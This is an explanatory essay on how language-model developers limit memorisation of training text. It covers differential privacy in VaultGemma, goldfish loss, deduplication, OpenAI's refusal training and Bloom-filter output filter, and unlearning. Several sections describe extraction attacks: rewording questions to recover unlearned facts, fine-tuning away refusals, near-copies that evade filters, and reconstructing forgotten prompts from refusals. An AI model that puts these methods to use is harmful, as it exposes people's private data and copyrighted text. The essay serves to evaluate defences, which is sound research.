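Differential privacy covers text that occurs only once. Let D and D′ be two collections of training data that differ in one example, and let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where the main limit fails. Suppose a model not trained on a certain letter would have a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a secret from it. If ε is 2 and δ is 10⁻¹⁰, training on the letter can multiply that chance by at most e^ε, or about 7.4, and then add at most δ, for a total of about 7.5 in a billion. This limit holds whatever the attacker already knows and however clever the attack is.

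Developers usually achieve this by changing each training step:

1. Compute the gradient for each example separately. This is a list of numbers showing how the example's loss changes with each weight.
2. If the gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise to every number in the total. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C.
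4. Divide by the number of examples in the batch and update the weights.

Clipping limits how much one example can contribute, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether a contribution of that size was there.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained in this way from the start. It was the largest open-weight model of its kind when Google released it. Google used a σ of 0.61 and batches of about 518,000 examples. Because the noise affects all of the roughly one billion weights, its total length is about 19,000 times C before the division in step 4 and 0.04 times C afterwards. With only 1,000 examples in a batch, the noise would still be about 19 times C after the division, while the average of the clipped gradients can't be longer than C. Private training therefore needs very large batches. With batches of 518,000 examples, the model's 100,000 training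 steps cover about 53 trillion tokens, roughly four times the size of its dataset.

VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The usual 50-token prefix test, run on about a million training passages, found no exact copies and no copies within 10% of the original. If the passages were a random sample, the rate of such copying is below about three in a million at 95% confidence.

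The rate was already low in ordinary models. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports rates below 0.1% for a family of models trained without differential privacy on the same data mixture as VaultGemma. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found much lower rates in the next family than in earlier models. VaultGemma is also smaller than any Gemma 2 model, which may explain part of the difference. The main advantage of differential privacy is therefore the guarantee, which also covers attacks that nobody has tried.

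The price in ability was high:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a plausible ending | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

The trivia score fell most, which fits the theory that accurate models need to store rare examples. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), VaultGemma averaged 39.5% for factual accuracy on scientific topics, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. But Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe, so differential privacy does not explain the whole gap.

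### Facts that appear in many places

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens. A private telephone number on ten web pages may appear in ten sequences, and a 100,000-token novel fills about 98. The team also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each repeated sequence separately.

When a secret appears in k sequences, the general rule multiplies ε by k. For ten sequences, the factor e^ε grows from e², or about 7.4, to e²⁰, or about 485 million. The secret's one-in-a-billion chance could then rise to about one half without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee therefore no longer offers useful protection, although the model may still not reveal the secret.

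Kandpal and colleagues consider deduplication necessary even with differential privacy. Deduplication works for identical pages, but it won't find a telephone number that ten people have written in ten different sentences. In principle, a developer could treat everything about one person as a single example, but on the open web they would first have to work out which pages are about whom.

Applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning takes less compute than using it throughout training, and it sharply reduced leakage in experiments by Lukas and colleagues. This could suit a hospital that wants to fine-tune an existing model on its own notes. But it does not protect text that the model memorised during pretraining, as *VaultGemma* points out.

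### Leaving gaps in the training text

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, tried a simpler change, which leaves some tokens out of the training loss:

loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens that aren't skipped. The model still uses a skipped token to predict later ones, but it is never trained to predict the skipped token itself. When generating the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and a wrong guess usually leads the output away from the original.

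In one example, a model gives each memorised token a probability of 0.999 and guesses each skipped token correctly with a probability of 0.95. It recites 256 tokens 77% of the time if none were skipped, but only 1% of the time if a third were.

The gaps have to be in the same place in every copy, or the model will eventually learn the whole passage. The program computes a number from the preceding 13 tokens and uses it to decide whether to skip the next one. Identical wording always produces the same gaps, but a changed word can move the gaps in the next 13 tokens, so the model may learn from one near-copy some of the tokens skipped in another.

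After 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles, an ordinary version of Llama 2 7B had memorised 84 of them, while a version that skipped a quarter of the tokens had memorised none. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times. Models that skipped a quarter or a third of the tokens reproduced these passages little better than a model that had never trained on them.

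The method also works in larger models. *Apertus* used it for models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Even for book passages planted 128 times in the training data, the models' output resembled the original no more than it resembled unrelated books. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), skipping only 2% of tokens prevented an 8-billion-parameter model from reciting long passages and did not lower its scores on standard tests.

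Skipping a quarter of the tokens slows learning, because a model needs about a third more text to train on the same number of tokens. Hans and colleagues found little difference in ability once they allowed for this. Membership tests still worked almost as well as on ordinary models, so the method prevents recitation but leaves evidence that a text was in the training data.

Skipping tokens may offer much less protection for personal details. If each digit of a ten-digit telephone number is one token and the program skips 2% of tokens, about 82% of numbers will have no gap. Skipping a quarter reduces this to about 6%, but an attacker who is missing one digit has only ten numbers to try.

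### Refusals and output filters

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), its brief in the authors' lawsuit, describes four measures against regurgitation: deduplication, adjustments to training, refusal training and an output filter.

OpenAI says it has deduplicated its training data since at least 2019. It added a search for near-copies with GPT-3, and later a search for repeated phrases, such as passages that many book reviews quote. It avoids reusing an excerpt until training has gone through the whole dataset. It also uses weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Both reduce overfitting, but Hans and colleagues cite earlier studies in which they did not prevent memorisation in large models.

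Refusal training teaches an already trained model to recognise and decline requests for copyrighted text. OpenAI says this was "enormously successful" in its internal evaluations. Independent tests suggest that it helps but leaves the text in the weights, as the fine-tuning attack on GPT-4o showed.

The filter checks the model's output as it is generated. Comparing everything with the full training data would be far too slow, so OpenAI uses a Bloom filter, which stores a list of passages in very compressed form. It works like this:

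1. Start with a long row of bits, all set to 0.
2. To add a passage, put it through several hash functions. Each one turns the passage into a position in the row, and the program sets the bit at that position to 1.
3. To check a piece of output, compute its positions in the same way. If any of those bits is 0, the text is not on the list. If all of them are 1, it probably is.

The filter never misses an exact copy of a listed passage, but it sometimes raises a false alarm because other passages have set the same bits. With n passages, m bits and k hash functions, the false-alarm rate is about

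(1 − e^(−kn/m))ᵏ

A Bloom filter with ten bits per passage and seven hash functions has a false-positive rate of 0.8%. At that setting, a list of a billion passages takes up 1.25 gigabytes, however long the passages are.

OpenAI's filter uses a list of sequences that the company's own tests found more likely to be regurgitated, so it cannot stop a memorised passage that those tests missed.

It can also miss altered copies, because changing a single character in a passage gives it completely different positions. Hans and colleagues criticise a similar filter, proposed by Ippolito and colleagues in 2022, for missing near-duplicates. This weakness is serious because models often produce near-copies. For the passage from *The Great Gatsby* described earlier, a filter that blocked only the exact 50 tokens would still leave at least a 57% chance of a near-copy.

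Listing shorter pieces of text would help a filter catch passages that the model has slightly altered. If a model replaces five tokens in a 50-token passage, at least eight of the original tokens in a row remain, and the filter could look for those. But many runs of eight tokens are ordinary phrases, so the filter would also block harmless answers.

Filters that block exact copies still reduce how often users receive copied text by accident, and most users are not trying to get round them. OpenAI calls its measures "highly effective" and cites the low rate of copied book passages in its chat logs. That rate depends on all four measures and on how rarely people ask for such text. To measure the filter's effect, OpenAI would have to compare the output with the filter on and off.

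### Unlearning

The surest way to remove a text from a model is to train a new model without it, but this is extremely expensive for a large model. Unlearning methods are meant to achieve the same result by adjusting the existing model until it behaves as if it had never trained on the text, while keeping its other abilities. This would be useful to a developer who has to delete someone's data from a model already in use.

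Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested whether unlearning really removes information from a model in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026). They trained Llama 3.2 3B on questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then used four unlearning methods to try to remove what it had learned about two of them (40 questions). Three of the methods penalise the original answers, and the fourth disrupts the model's internal signals when it processes the text to be forgotten. On the usual measure, where 1 means the model is indistinguishable from one never trained on the two authors, the methods scored between 0.77 and 0.999.

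The researchers then had another model reword the questions in eight styles and try again when an attempt failed. A separate model judged whether each answer revealed the supposedly forgotten information. The average success rate ranged from 72.8% to 84.3%, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5% without unlearning.

The 84.3% figure probably overstates how much information the model retained. When one of the researchers checked ten answers by hand, the automatic judge had classified seven correctly. Two of its mistakes were to count wrong answers as leaks. One of those answers, from the method with the 84.3% rate, described an invented author as an expert in computer programming.

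Some correct answers could also be guesses. In the paper's main example, the model correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which the name itself suggests. Running the same attack on a model that had never trained on the two authors would show how often guessing works. Guessing cannot explain every answer, because in one case the model repeated a long sentence about an author's themes almost word for word. The study is good evidence that a high score on the usual measure does not prove that a model has forgotten, but weak evidence about the exact rate of recovery. It also covers only one small model and 40 questions.

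*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that unlearning often seemed to remove more than 80% of the personal details it targeted. But in one test, the study recovered 97% of the supposedly removed postcodes from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers, even though postcodes are much harder to guess than a birthplace that matches a surname.

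新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an Anthropic study of 23 models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous knowledge about hacking. Some scored close to 25% on four-option multiple-choice questions, no better than guessing. But when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right one first for most of the questions they could answer before unlearning. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some correct answers rank first again. The study tested general knowledge rather than passages of training text, but its results suggest that unlearning often blocks an answer without erasing it.

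Even if a model really has lost a fact, it may be able to infer it from others. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) therefore also remove related facts that support the target fact. They report much deeper forgetting without serious damage to the model's other abilities. For personal data, this could mean removing true and harmless facts about other people.

Unlearning can create a new leak. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) shows that an attacker can use a model's refusals to reconstruct the questions its developer made it forget. If a developer removes a person's medical history on request, an unusually firm refusal to discuss that person's health could reveal that the history was removed.

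### What is stored and what is shown

An attacker who downloads the weights can ignore any filter and train away the refusals, so for open-weight models, only reducing what the model stores gives lasting protection.

| Defence | Does it reduce what is stored? | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Yes, for repeated text | Near-copies, short quotations and secrets that occur once |
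| Differential privacy | Yes, with a guarantee for each sequence | Facts spread over many sequences |
| Goldfish loss | Yes, for long passages | Short details and evidence of membership |
| Refusal training | Little evidence that it does | Text that fine-tuning or persistent prompting can bring out |
| Output filter | No | Altered or unlisted passages, and any downloaded model |
| Unlearning | Sometimes, but often it only hides text | Answers that other questions or tests can recover |

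The best defence depends on what the developer wants to protect. Deduplication is useless for a medical record that occurs once, and differential privacy is the only defence here with a guarantee. That guarantee gives very little protection to a novel that thousands of websites quote, for which the goldfish loss has the best experimental support. Neither method can help someone whose details are already in a finished model. Unless the developer retrains it, that person must rely on unlearning, refusals and filters, which may stop the chatbot from showing the details without removing them from its weights.
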